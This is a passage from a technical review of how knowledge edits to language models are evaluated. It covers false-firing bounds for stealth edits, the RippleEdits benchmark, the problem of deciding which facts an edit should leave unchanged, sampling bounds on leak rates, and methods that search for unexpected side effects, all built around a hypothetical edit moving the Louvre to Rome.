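INLAY remained weak on questions about the edited subject's other relations. For example, a question about when the Louvre was built shares its most distinctive word, "Louvre", with an edit to the museum's location. INLAY's gate fired wrongly in 97% of such cases, and an extra check on the relation reduced this only to 67%. Singh later found that a bug had disabled the check in the published runs on RippleEdits, which tests such questions. Fixing the bug raised INLAY's overall score there by only 0.003 on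 GPT-J and 0.002 on Qwen.

On RippleEdits, INLAY lost to retrieval with both Qwen and GPT-J, and to WISE with GPT-J. On CounterFact with Qwen, WISE scored 0.95 and INLAY 0.89 on the harmonic mean of edit success, paraphrase success and specificity. Singh is the study's only author and used a single retrieval setup, so other researchers still need to test how well the results generalize. The explanation for the ideal router's result doesn't depend on INLAY, though, because it follows from the content of the queries.

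### A limit on false firing

Testing can find false firings only on the inputs tried. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove an upper limit on the probability of a false firing for prompts drawn at random from a chosen distribution. They scale the model's activations at a prompt's last token to a vector of length 1. Each edit has a detector neuron, which in its simplest form fires when the cosine similarity between a new prompt's vector and the edited prompt's vector exceeds 1 − θ. This is equivalent to the distance between the vectors being below $\sqrt{2\theta}$, so GRACE's radius test is a variant of the same detector. Sutton and colleagues use a θ of 0.005, so the distance must be below 0.1.

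The limit depends on how widely the prompts' vectors spread out. Sutton and colleagues measure this by the intrinsic dimension, which for two vectors $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from a distribution $D$ is

$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\bigl(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\bigr)$$

The fewer pairs of prompts lie close together, the higher $n$ is. For points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, with δ = 0, it equals *d*. The theorem states that

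$$P(\text{the detector fires}) \le 2^{-(1+n)/2}, \qquad n = n\bigl(D,\, 2\theta(\theta - 2)\bigr)$$

For *n* = 20, the limit is 2⁻¹⁰·⁵, or about 0.0007.

To prove the theorem, suppose the detector fires on a random prompt with probability *P*, so it fires on both of two independent prompts with probability *P*². When it fires on both, their vectors are within some angle of the edited prompt's vector, and so within twice that angle of each other. *P*² therefore can't exceed the probability that two random prompts are that close, which by the definition of *n* is $2^{-(1+n)}$. Taking the square root gives the theorem's bound on *P*.

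The argument works for any edited prompt, but only if new prompts come from the chosen distribution. Sutton and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia to estimate the dimension. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about the Louvre, and the detector fires on all of these and on nothing else. It then fires with probability 0.0001, well below the limit of 0.0007, although the edit has damaged every other fact about the museum. A museum's chatbot would receive far more of these questions, and its operators would have to estimate *n* again from their visitors' prompts.

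The theorem also suits very narrow edits. Sutton and colleagues want to correct the response to a single prompt, so the detector should not fire even on a paraphrase. Making the Louvre edit cover paraphrases requires raising θ, which lowers *n* and weakens the limit. Making many edits also weakens it. With 1,000 detectors, each with a limit of 0.0007, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of any of them firing is at most about 0.7.

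Actual rates were much lower. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, almost no other prompts from the same dataset triggered an edit's detector. Early layers, which had a lower intrinsic dimension, did worse.

The theorem covers only the detector, and in one version of the method the model can change even when the detector doesn't fire. In that version, Sutton and colleagues avoid adding parts to the model by overwriting an existing neuron, the one with the smallest incoming weights. In later layers, losing that neuron accounted for most of the rise in perplexity. Their other version puts the detectors in a new block, which adds exactly zero to the model's activations when no detector fires.

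## Deciding which inputs must stay unchanged

The complement of the Louvre edit is everything the edit should leave alone, so nobody can list it without first working out what the edit implies. Here are ten questions, sorted on the assumption that the museum really is in Rome:

| Question | Answer before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Should change, to Italy |
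| What is the largest museum in Paris? | The Louvre | Should change, to another museum |
| When did the Louvre open as a museum? | 1793 | Should stay |
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Should stay |
| Which city is the Colosseum in? | Rome | Should stay |
| Which city is the Louvre Abu Dhabi in? | Abu Dhabi | Should stay |
| Which city would I visit to see the *Mona Lisa*? | Paris | Disputed: Rome, unless the painting stayed behind |
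| Which river runs past the Louvre? | The Seine | Disputed: perhaps the Tiber |
| Which country's kings used the Louvre as a palace? | France | Disputed |
| Which museums should I visit in Rome? | The Capitoline Museums, among others | Disputed: may now include the Louvre |

No rule about wording would sort these questions correctly. The one about the largest museum in Paris never names the Louvre but needs a new answer, and the one about the Louvre Abu Dhabi contains the name but should keep its answer. Whether an answer should change can also depend on what the model answered before the edit. If the unedited model answers that the Musée d'Orsay is the largest museum in Paris, moving the Louvre should not change that answer.

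Much of the dispute arises because it is unclear whether the edit means that the Louvre moved to Rome or was always there. If it moved last year, French kings still used it as a palace. If it was always in Rome, they probably didn't, and even its opening date is less certain, because France's revolutionary government created the museum in 1793 from a royal palace in Paris.

### The six criteria of RippleEdits

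Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tried to sort such questions by rule. They call an edit's consequences its ripple effects, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The Louvre is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, so the Louvre is in Italy |
| Compositionality I | The mayor of the Louvre's city is now the mayor of Rome |
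| Compositionality II | The museum that holds the *Mona Lisa* is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | The "Musée du Louvre" is in Rome too |
| Preservation | After an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson is still his sister |
| Relation specificity | The Louvre's opening date stays the same |

The preservation and relation specificity tests check answers that must stay the same, and the other four check answers that the edit should change. To separate the two kinds of answer, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on each of 54 relations. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change as well. A program then looks up the subject's facts in Wikidata. Facts whose relation is on the edited relation's list get a new answer from a hand-written rule, and the rest must stay as they were.

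An example from Cohen and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide which facts an edit should leave unchanged. To illustrate relation specificity, they say that changing Prince's sibling should not change his mother. But their rules list "mother" as depending on "sibling", so Prince would acquire his new sibling's mother. Both are defensible, since the new sibling could be a half-brother with a different mother.

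The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the subsets in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to random subjects and 1,000 false edits to popular ones. The researchers scored only edits that took effect, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so an unedited model would score 100 on both preservation tests. These are some of the results:

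| Model and editor | Relation specificity: recent | Random | Popular | Preservation: recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 60.0 | 39.4 | 22.3 | 99.4 | 15.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 42.2 | 39.9 | 24.8 | 98.6 | 18.2 | 100 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 97.6 | 17.8 | 100 |
| LLaMA 7B, edit in the prompt | 77.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |

After ROME edits to popular subjects, GPT-J kept only 22.3% of the facts about each subject that should have stayed the same, and it got only 5.5% of the edits' logical consequences right.

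Putting the edit in the prompt, with the words "Imagine that", did better on nearly every measure. It still lost 22% to 30% of the subject's other facts without changing any weights, so some of the loss under ROME may also have a cause other than damaged weights. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA across the whole benchmark, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases with the edit in the prompt and in 45% with ROME. Some of the facts counted as lost may therefore be cases where the model declined to answer because the prompt described an imaginary world.

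The preservation scores range from about 15 to 100 across subsets. They are less reliable than the scores for relation specificity, because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits and an answer passes if it matches any one of the remaining correct objects.

Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found all of them sound, meaning that the types matched and no question asked, for example, for the capital of a person. They didn't check whether each answer should change or stay the same, and they acknowledge that they know of no automatic way to decide this.

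### Does a false fact have one correct set of consequences?

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that both the way researchers define editing and the benchmarks they use are flawed. Editing is a kind of belief revision, which concerns how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades without agreeing on a theory.

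Suppose a reliable source reveals that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it is unclear what probability a model should give to "American" as Obama's nationality after this edit. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but in cases like this no world is clearly the most similar. The same problem arises whenever an edit denies something true. For example, if the British prime minister doesn't live at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

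Editing datasets also leave out context that would help determine which other facts should change. They give a pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation. A person who heard this could ask whether someone had moved the tower. The consequences of more extreme edits are hard even to imagine. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and claimed it was rock.

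The argument also applies to some true facts, but with false ones there is no obvious way to find out what else would change. If the Louvre really moved, newspapers would report what had happened to the *Mona Lisa*, and a researcher could look it up.

Hase and colleagues add that many consequences are a matter of degree. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but it's hard to say by how much. The strict requirement handles such cases poorly because it divides inputs into those that may change and those that may not change at all. After the edit that moves the Louvre, a model might reasonably give a lower estimate of how many tourists visit Paris, and a test based on KL divergence would count that as damage.

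One reply is to stipulate the consequences of a false edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a language model to grade answers after false edits and instructs it to treat the reference answers as "the only authority", regardless of real-world facts. This makes the grading consistent, but it means that whoever wrote the reference answers decided what else would be true if the edit were true.

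Another option is to supply the missing context. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* trains on a short news report about each change instead of a bare fact. The report on Google's move to New York says that the old Mountain View campus stays open as a technology hub, which the bare edit does not specify. This works less well for absurd edits. When the edit is that baseball began in Japan, the story says that Dutch traders brought the game to America, which resolves one uncertainty by adding more false facts.

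Realistic edits also seem easier for models to use. With this method, Qwen3-32B answered 93.8% of multi-step questions about realistic changes correctly when it gave only an answer, and 94.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first. For false edits from an older benchmark, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. In one example, the model recalls the edited fact, calls it fictional and returns to what it learned in training.

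Realistic or true edits can still do damage, though. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study on synthetic facts, found that even edits correcting a model's mistakes lowered its accuracy on both related and unrelated facts. False edits that conflicted more strongly with the model's other knowledge did more harm.

Hase and colleagues propose their own solution, which uses artificial data. They generate noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, train a language model on them from scratch, and fit a Bayesian model to the same data. For any edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability each related statement should have afterward, and so how much it should change. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these after an edit. The test is precise because the researchers know how the sentences were generated, which nobody can know for a model trained on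 the web.

Their argument is convincing for questions like the one about the river, but it doesn't show that every label is arbitrary. On any sensible reading of the Louvre edit, the Eiffel Tower stays in Paris. A benchmark can test the clear cases and leave out the disputed ones, as long as it reports how many it left out.

### Two ways to draw the line wrongly

Someone who makes the complement too wide includes real consequences of the edit, and then marks a model down for getting them right. A complement that is too narrow leaves out facts that should have stayed, so damage to them goes unnoticed. Take the six undisputed questions about the Louvre and three imaginary editors that all install "Rome" successfully:

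| Editor | Too wide: all six must stay | Too narrow: only the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum must stay | Correct: four must stay | Correct: two must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the consequences | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Changes only the edited sentence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Answers "Rome" whenever a question names the Louvre | 3 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

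With the wide complement as the set of inputs that must stay unchanged, the shallow editor scores higher than the editor that also changes the answers that follow from the edit. With the narrow complement, all three editors get perfect scores, even though the third answers "Rome" when asked for an opening date. The correct complement reveals the third editor's error but still can't separate the other two. Only questions whose answers should change can separate them.

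Both mistakes can occur in practice. CounterFact's neighborhood score leaves out the subject's other facts, so its set of inputs that must stay unchanged is narrow. Its search for other things located in Paris could also return the Louvre's glass pyramid, whose location should change with the museum's. *SAKE* (2025), which edits a model by steering its activations, says that an edit should affect "all knowledge directly connected to this fact". Its examples are logical implications, but a loose reading of the phrase could excuse a change to almost any fact about the Louvre.

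### A complement in layers

Since no single set of questions covers the complement, a careful test can divide it by how each input relates to the edit:

| Layer | Example for the Louvre edit | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, another relation | "The Louvre opened in" | The edit has overwritten other facts about the museum |
| Same relation, another subject | "The Eiffel Tower is located in" | The new answer has spread to similar subjects, or the old one has become harder to produce |
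| Subjects that truly have the new answer | "The Colosseum is located in" | The edit has disturbed what the model knows about Rome |
| Prompts that mention the edit | "The Louvre is in Rome. Obama was born in" | The edited answer intrudes whenever the subject comes up |
| Unrelated text | A page of Python code | The edit has changed grammar, style or fluency |
| Other tasks | Arithmetic or commonsense questions | The edit has damaged general abilities |

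A good score on one layer is weak evidence of a good score on the others. ROME and T-Patcher have opposite weaknesses in the first two layers, so averaging the scores from those layers could make the two methods look alike.

The layer for subjects that truly have the new answer is useful for catching edits where installing one fact about Rome weakens others. It needs questions about Paris beside it, because an editor that made the model answer "Rome" to everything would get full marks on this layer.

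The layers also differ in how much judgment they require. Unrelated text needs no labels, because researchers can compare the model's output before and after the edit. The subject's other relations require the most judgment, because many of the edit's real consequences are among them. ROME also does most of its damage there, so researchers who want to avoid disputes about labels will tend to test the layers where there is the least damage to find.

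### Same-target controls for memorized text

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses three such layers for a different kind of edit, which stops a model from reciting a memorized passage. The inputs that must stay unchanged are easier to define here, because a passage has no logical consequences. If a model stops completing the first line of *Pride and Prejudice*, none of its other answers have to change as a result.

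Each neuron in the edited layers adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by the neuron's activity. The OVE-MA method alters a few of these vectors so that they contribute less to chosen words of the passage. The same neurons are active in other texts, where those words may be correct.

The first layer of tests checks whether suppressing a word in one passage also harms correct predictions of that word elsewhere. For every word that the methods might suppress, the researchers searched about 30,000 sentences for other places where it comes next. They excluded sentences that overlap with the passage, kept up to 20 places where the unedited model was most confident, and counted how many of the model's correct predictions became wrong. They call these tests same-target controls. The Louvre edit suppresses "Paris", so the matching control is a question about the Eiffel Tower,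 which has the same answer, rather than one about the Colosseum.

The second layer is the KL divergence at 20 random points in ordinary text for each edit. The third is encyclopedia text and three general benchmarks. The table shows each method's results after single edits. A passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 attempts reproduced it closely. REVS is an earlier method that makes hundreds of small changes per passage.

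| Model and editor | Passages still recoverable | Same-target predictions broken | KL on random contexts | Largest benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA, up to 5 changes | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.34 points |
| OLMo-7B, OVE-MA, up to 20 changes | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.55 points |
| OLMo-7B, REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.20 points |
| Llama-2 7B, OVE-MA, up to 5 changes | 57.7% | 4.3% | 0.0024 | 0.04 points |
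| Llama-2 7B, OVE-MA, up to 20 changes | 18.0% | 16.0% | 0.0148 | 0.15 points |
| Llama-2 7B, REVS | 14.0% | 12.4% | 1.06 | 8.77 points |

On OLMo-7B, the stronger version of OVE-MA broke more than half of the same-target predictions, but no benchmark score moved by more than 0.55 points. Someone who ran only the benchmarks would have missed this damage. The true damage may be worse, because the researchers tested the predictions the model was most confident in, which should be the hardest to change.

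Broad test inputs, such as random text and benchmarks, are still worth including. On Llama-2, REVS broke fewer same-target predictions than the stronger OVE-MA, but it disturbed predictions on random text about 70 times as much and lowered one benchmark score by up to 8.77 points. REVS's settings were a poor fit for Llama-2 because some thresholds exceeded the size of its vocabulary, but the KL divergence was still 0.69 after the thresholds were adjusted.

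### When other edits change the labels

Edits in the same batch can change each other's consequences. Suppose a batch contains the Louvre edit, which moves the museum to Rome, and a second edit that moves Rome from Italy to France. The Louvre is then still in France, so a question about its country, which was in the scope of the first edit, has the same answer as before the batch.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* avoids such collisions by banning questions about changes of political office. Its realistic benchmark installs 38 new facts, many of them about heads of government. The permitted questions and a set of unedited facts from an existing benchmark total 559 items, and Qwen3-32B answered 97.0% of these correctly before editing.

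The ban keeps the labels correct, but it also removes the questions most likely to reveal leaks. If an edited model also named the new British prime minister as the leader of Norway, the remaining questions would probably not reveal it. The paper reports that models sometimes apply the new facts too widely. The researchers knew all 38 facts, so they could have checked each proposed question against the list and kept those about offices that no edit changes.

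On these questions, a model edited with ROME kept 88.6% of the answers that should not have changed when it reasoned aloud first, up from 76.3% when it replied directly. But the share of edits that took effect fell from 90.3% to 5.3%. Reasoning seems to have made the model return to its old knowledge, including the facts the edits were meant to replace.

### Choosing both sets before the edit

In most of these designs, researchers choose the questions after building the editor. Huang and colleagues make this choice as part of each edit. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), uses logical rules to generate related facts that should change, and collects others that should stay the same.

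They do this because an edit can spread to closely related facts whether or not those facts should change. In their tests on GPT-J, five existing editors correctly changed an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also damaged about two thirds of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit correctly changed more related facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also did more damage (71.2% against 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph, was the best of the five on both measures, so an editor can correctly change more related facts without doing more damage.

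Edits damaged protected facts more when the keys of those facts were closer to the edited key, and when those keys were tightly clustered. Facts that should change had better results when their keys were moderately close to the edited key, but sometimes had worse results when the keys were very close, because one matrix then had to produce different outputs for nearly the same input. These are correlations, but they agree with the algebra of the leak fraction.

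JNO searches for an output vector $v_i$ for the edited fact and for each related fact that should change. With $k_i$ for the key, $W$ for the matrix and $o_i^*$ for the desired answer, it minimizes

$$\sum_i -\ln P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes the new answers probable. The second keeps each change small, with a penalty that grows with $d_i$, the highest absolute cosine similarity between the fact's key and any protected key. The third discourages very different outputs for facts with similar keys, since $s_{ij}$ grows as two keys become more similar. If the planned outputs still don't make the new answers probable enough, JNO does not apply the edit.

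The extra protection is modest, because $d_i$ can't exceed 1 and so can at most double the penalty. By the researchers' own bound, if an edited key points in the same direction as a protected one, the edit can't change anything without disturbing the protected output. The Louvre's city and its opening date are close to this case, because they share a key wherever the question begins with the museum's name.

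With Llama 3, JNO nevertheless scored 72.4 for relation specificity on popular subjects in RippleEdits, compared with 58.7 for the best competing method. For logical generalization, it scored 72.1, compared with 63.1. JNO refused 3.7% of the edits, which counted against it. With refusals turned off, it scored 66.5 and 66.4 respectively, still ahead of the competing methods.

Removing the second term of the formula lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points but logical generalization by only 1.3 points. Removing the third term lowered them by 4.1 and 10.9 points, respectively. The two terms thus have fairly separate effects, which suggests that propagation and preservation may be less closely linked than the paper's framing implies.

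JNO depends on the accuracy of two lists, one of facts that should change and one of facts that should be preserved. In an audit of 600 requests, 92.8% of the sampled facts on the first list and 95.4% of those on the second were correctly placed, but about one request in ten had at least one wrong or conflicting entry. The method also plans its edits around the same kinds of facts that the benchmark tests, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back some of the facts that should change would make a stronger test.

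## What can be concluded about inputs that were never tested

However well researchers choose the facts that should change and the facts that should stay, most possible inputs go untested. A random sample from a stated distribution of inputs, such as the questions a chatbot's users ask in a month, can support an upper limit on the share of those inputs that the edit affects. Showing that the edit affects no input in a stated region requires a proof, unless the region is small enough to test every input in it.

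### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an edit changes the answer to a share *p* of the inputs in some distribution, and a researcher tests *n* inputs drawn independently from it. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

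The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) uses it to judge whether a data stream is still likely to contain anything new.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
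| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% |

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the size of the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. The paper assumes that the tests are independent and equally likely to fail, and it treats the result as a rule of thumb because some ages are harder to estimate than others. With random sampling, the equation holds even if some prompts are much more fragile than others, because every draw has the same probability *p* of picking one that fails.

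Lack of independence is a bigger problem for tests of edits. A CounterFact record has about ten neighborhood prompts, so even if they were independent, a perfect score on one edit would leave a failure rate of up to 26% possible. The ten prompts for the Danielle Darrieux edit include repeats of the same person, so they count as fewer than ten independent tests. They also came from a Wikidata search, so the bound would apply to subjects that such a search returns, not to the questions people ask.

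Pooling the prompts from thousands of edits gives a much smaller upper bound on the leak rate, but that bound applies to the average edit. If an editor ruined the neighbors of one edit in 10,000, a test of 2,000 edits would have about an 82% chance of including no such edit.

The sample used for the bound must also be new, so a researcher who adjusts an editor until it passes a set of prompts can't reuse those prompts. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method. They set the software's threshold after seeing the test results, which may make the software look more reliable than it is.

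Finally, the conclusion depends on what counts as a failure. If any change in any probability counted, most weight edits would fail on nearly every input. A workable definition might be a changed top answer, or a KL divergence above a set threshold. A small average KL in the sample is weaker evidence than a low failure rate, because KL has no upper limit and a few untested prompts could have very large values.

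*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) applies a sampling bound to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Instead of changing facts, the edits flip the sign of, shrink or delete any combination of 21,874 chosen weights in the output layer. A text fails if any permitted edit could change any of the required predictions. Of 8,192 texts, 11 (0.13%) failed in at least one of three settings, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.371%. No permitted edit can change the required predictions on a text that passes, but for untested texts the paper only bounds the failure rate, and only for texts drawn from the stated population. The paper also bounds the average increase in the model's loss, using a clipped version whose values cannot grow without limit.

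### Why random sampling misses the neighbors

Suppose that one query in 100,000 is about a neighbor of the edited fact, and that the edit gives half of these queries a wrong answer while leaving everything else intact. The overall failure rate is one in 200,000. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.000005)} \approx 600{,}000$$

random queries. A sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of containing even one neighbor. If it came back clean, the bound of 0.1% would be true but not much use, because the failure rate it allows is 100 times the share of all queries that concern neighbors. Every neighbor could be wrong.

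Suppose neighbors of the edited fact make up one query in 100,000, and half of them fail after the edit. A researcher who samples only neighbors then has a 97% chance of seeing a failure within five prompts. If 300 sampled neighbors all passed instead, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of neighbors fail, or one query in ten million overall. Supporting the same overall bound with random queries would take about 30 million of them without a failure.

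Each layer of the complement therefore needs its own sample and its own bound. If there are six layers and each bound holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. To have 95% confidence in all six, each bound must hold with about 99.2% confidence, which takes 1.6 times as many tests per layer.

A bound on leaks among neighbors applies only to the kind of neighbor the researcher sampled. If nobody anticipated a kind of leak, no group of test inputs will have been sampled specifically to find it. Tests on random text may catch it, but only if it is common there. Two recent methods try to find leaks without requiring researchers to list the questions in advance.

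### Perturbing the embeddings around an edit

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add random noise to these vectors to create inputs near the edited prompt without anyone having to write them. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, is named for "embedding-virtualized knowledge".

Embedding Stability is the average cosine similarity between the final hidden states of the unedited and edited models on 6,000 noisy inputs. The final hidden state is the vector from which a model computes the next token. The inputs are three noisy versions of each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts. One version has noise on the subject's tokens, another on the relation's tokens, and the third on the whole prompt. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every component. Text Stability is the same measure on 5,000 ordinary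 CounterFact prompts.

These are the scores for LLaMA3 after 1,000 edits:

| Editor | Neighborhood Score | Embedding Stability | Text Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| PRUNE | 56.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| RECT | 70.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how robust editors are, because editors whose edits succeed more than 90% of the time have stability scores below 90. But the stability scores are cosine similarities, not success rates, and a similarity of 0.83 doesn't mean that 17% of the facts changed. The stability scores also add little to the ranking of editors. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Embedding Stability puts the six editors in the same order as the Neighborhood Score. On LLaMA3,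 the only difference is that AlphaEdit drops from second place to fourth.

Embedding Stability also has a problem with scope. If a little noise on "is located in" doesn't change the prompt's meaning, the edited model should answer "Rome", but Embedding Stability penalizes that answer.

More seriously, the noisy inputs may not represent any real text. Every token has one fixed embedding, so a user's prompt can never produce the vectors between these embeddings. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs "do not necessarily correspond to explicit textual facts". In their two-dimensional plot, the noisy inputs occupy different regions from CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. They interpret this as broader coverage, but the plot would look the same if the noise had produced inputs unlike anything people write.

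Their companion method offers some indirect evidence. EVK-Align adds a penalty to the search for an edit, so that the model's output on noisy prompts stays close to what it was:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \hat x_i)\,\|\,p'(\cdot \mid \hat x_i)\bigr)$$

Here the $\hat x_i$ are the noisy prompts, and λ sets their weight. EVK-Edit, in the last row of the table, is AlphaEdit with this penalty. On LLaMA3, it raised the Neighborhood Score by 2.8 points and lowered success on rephrased prompts by about 1.5. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the score rose by about two points and success on rephrased prompts fell by about one.

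The gain shrank as the noise increased. With the other settings held fixed, a standard deviation of 0.1 gave a Neighborhood Score of 80.3 on LLaMA3, 0.3 gave 78.3 and 0.5 gave 77.7, against 77.2 for AlphaEdit alone. Preserving the output on slightly noisy prompts therefore protected real neighbors, but most of the benefit was gone at the noise level EVK-Bench uses. I think this suggests that inputs very close to a real prompt represent real text to some extent and that those farther away mostly don't, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of edits.

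To save time, EVK-Align computes the KL divergence only over the 10 (later 50) tokens that are most probable under the unedited model, after rescaling both distributions to sum to one over those tokens. If "Rome" is not among them, its probability can rise without any penalty as long as the probabilities of the listed tokens stay in the same proportions.

### Comparing what the two models write

The other method looks for differences in ordinary prose. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the original and modified models the same prompts and let both write freely, up to 112 tokens at a time. The prompts come from three existing collections: one on personality and values, one on common misconceptions, and one made up of the openings of Wikipedia sentences. The researchers divide the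 prompts into 200 groups by topic.

For each group, a strong language model (GPT-5) receives 20 responses from each of the two models and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A cheaper model then tests the hypothesis on responses GPT-5 did not receive. It gets the hypothesis and one response at a time, without a label showing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the original model. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

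To check the procedure, the researchers secretly instructed one of two identical models to act out a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism. They tested 36 personas with four runs each. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that identified the persona, even though the researchers counted only prompts about other topics.

In one experiment, Llama3-8B received ten ROME edits, one after another. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. After the edits, the model's output often shifted to politics or human rights in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. In one group of Wikipedia openings, the original model mostly described the subjects as entertainers, while the edited model described them as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. The edited model also tended to treat prompts as psychological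 assessments and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Hypotheses that passed (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 41 |
| Wikipedia openings | 50 | 37 |
| Common misconceptions | 15 | 13 |

Pope and colleagues plausibly attribute the drift partly to the Tirana edit, but the other edits may also have contributed. One gave Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, as the place where Mohammad Naseem lived when he died, and another changed the year in which the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service. None of the ten mentions Belarus. The researchers tested the edits only together, so we can't tell which ones caused the drift.

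Conventional tests would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the model had started writing about Albania. When the model only had to answer yes or no to the statements about personality, its probabilities moved by 0.015 on average, which looks harmless. But its average score on neighborhood questions was 0.80, and only five of the ten edits had a perfect score.

To pass, a hypothesis only has to help the testing model tell the two models apart, so it may still be wrong in some details. The number that pass also depends on the testing model, averaging 29 per collection for Qwen, 17 for GPT-5-nano and 14 for Gemini. False alarms seem uncommon, since none of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

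The method is much better at finding common changes than rare ones. The researchers measure separation by AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random response from the edited one, where 0.5 is chance. If the edit visibly changes a share *q* of the responses and leaves the rest indistinguishable, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + *q*/2. On the Wikipedia openings, the weakest hypothesis that passed had an average AUC of 0.577, which corresponds to a change in about 15% of the responses in a group. An edit that damaged one answer in a thousand would go unnoticed. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline can miss rare failures and that its findings depend on the prompts. The method can identify a kind of damage that nobody thought to test for, and researchers can then write targeted questions about it and compute a bound for them.

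### Proofs about every input in a region

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, October 2026) proves claims about how edits affect every input in a continuous region. The edits switch off part of a small network to remove one skill, A, and preserve another, B, so they are not factual edits either. Each skill has an exact definition, such as detecting whether the input contains more opening quotation marks than closing ones, and its own output, which is positive when the network detects the pattern. A counts as removed if its output is zero or below throughout a region where it used to be positive, and B counts as preserved if its output stays on the correct side of zero.

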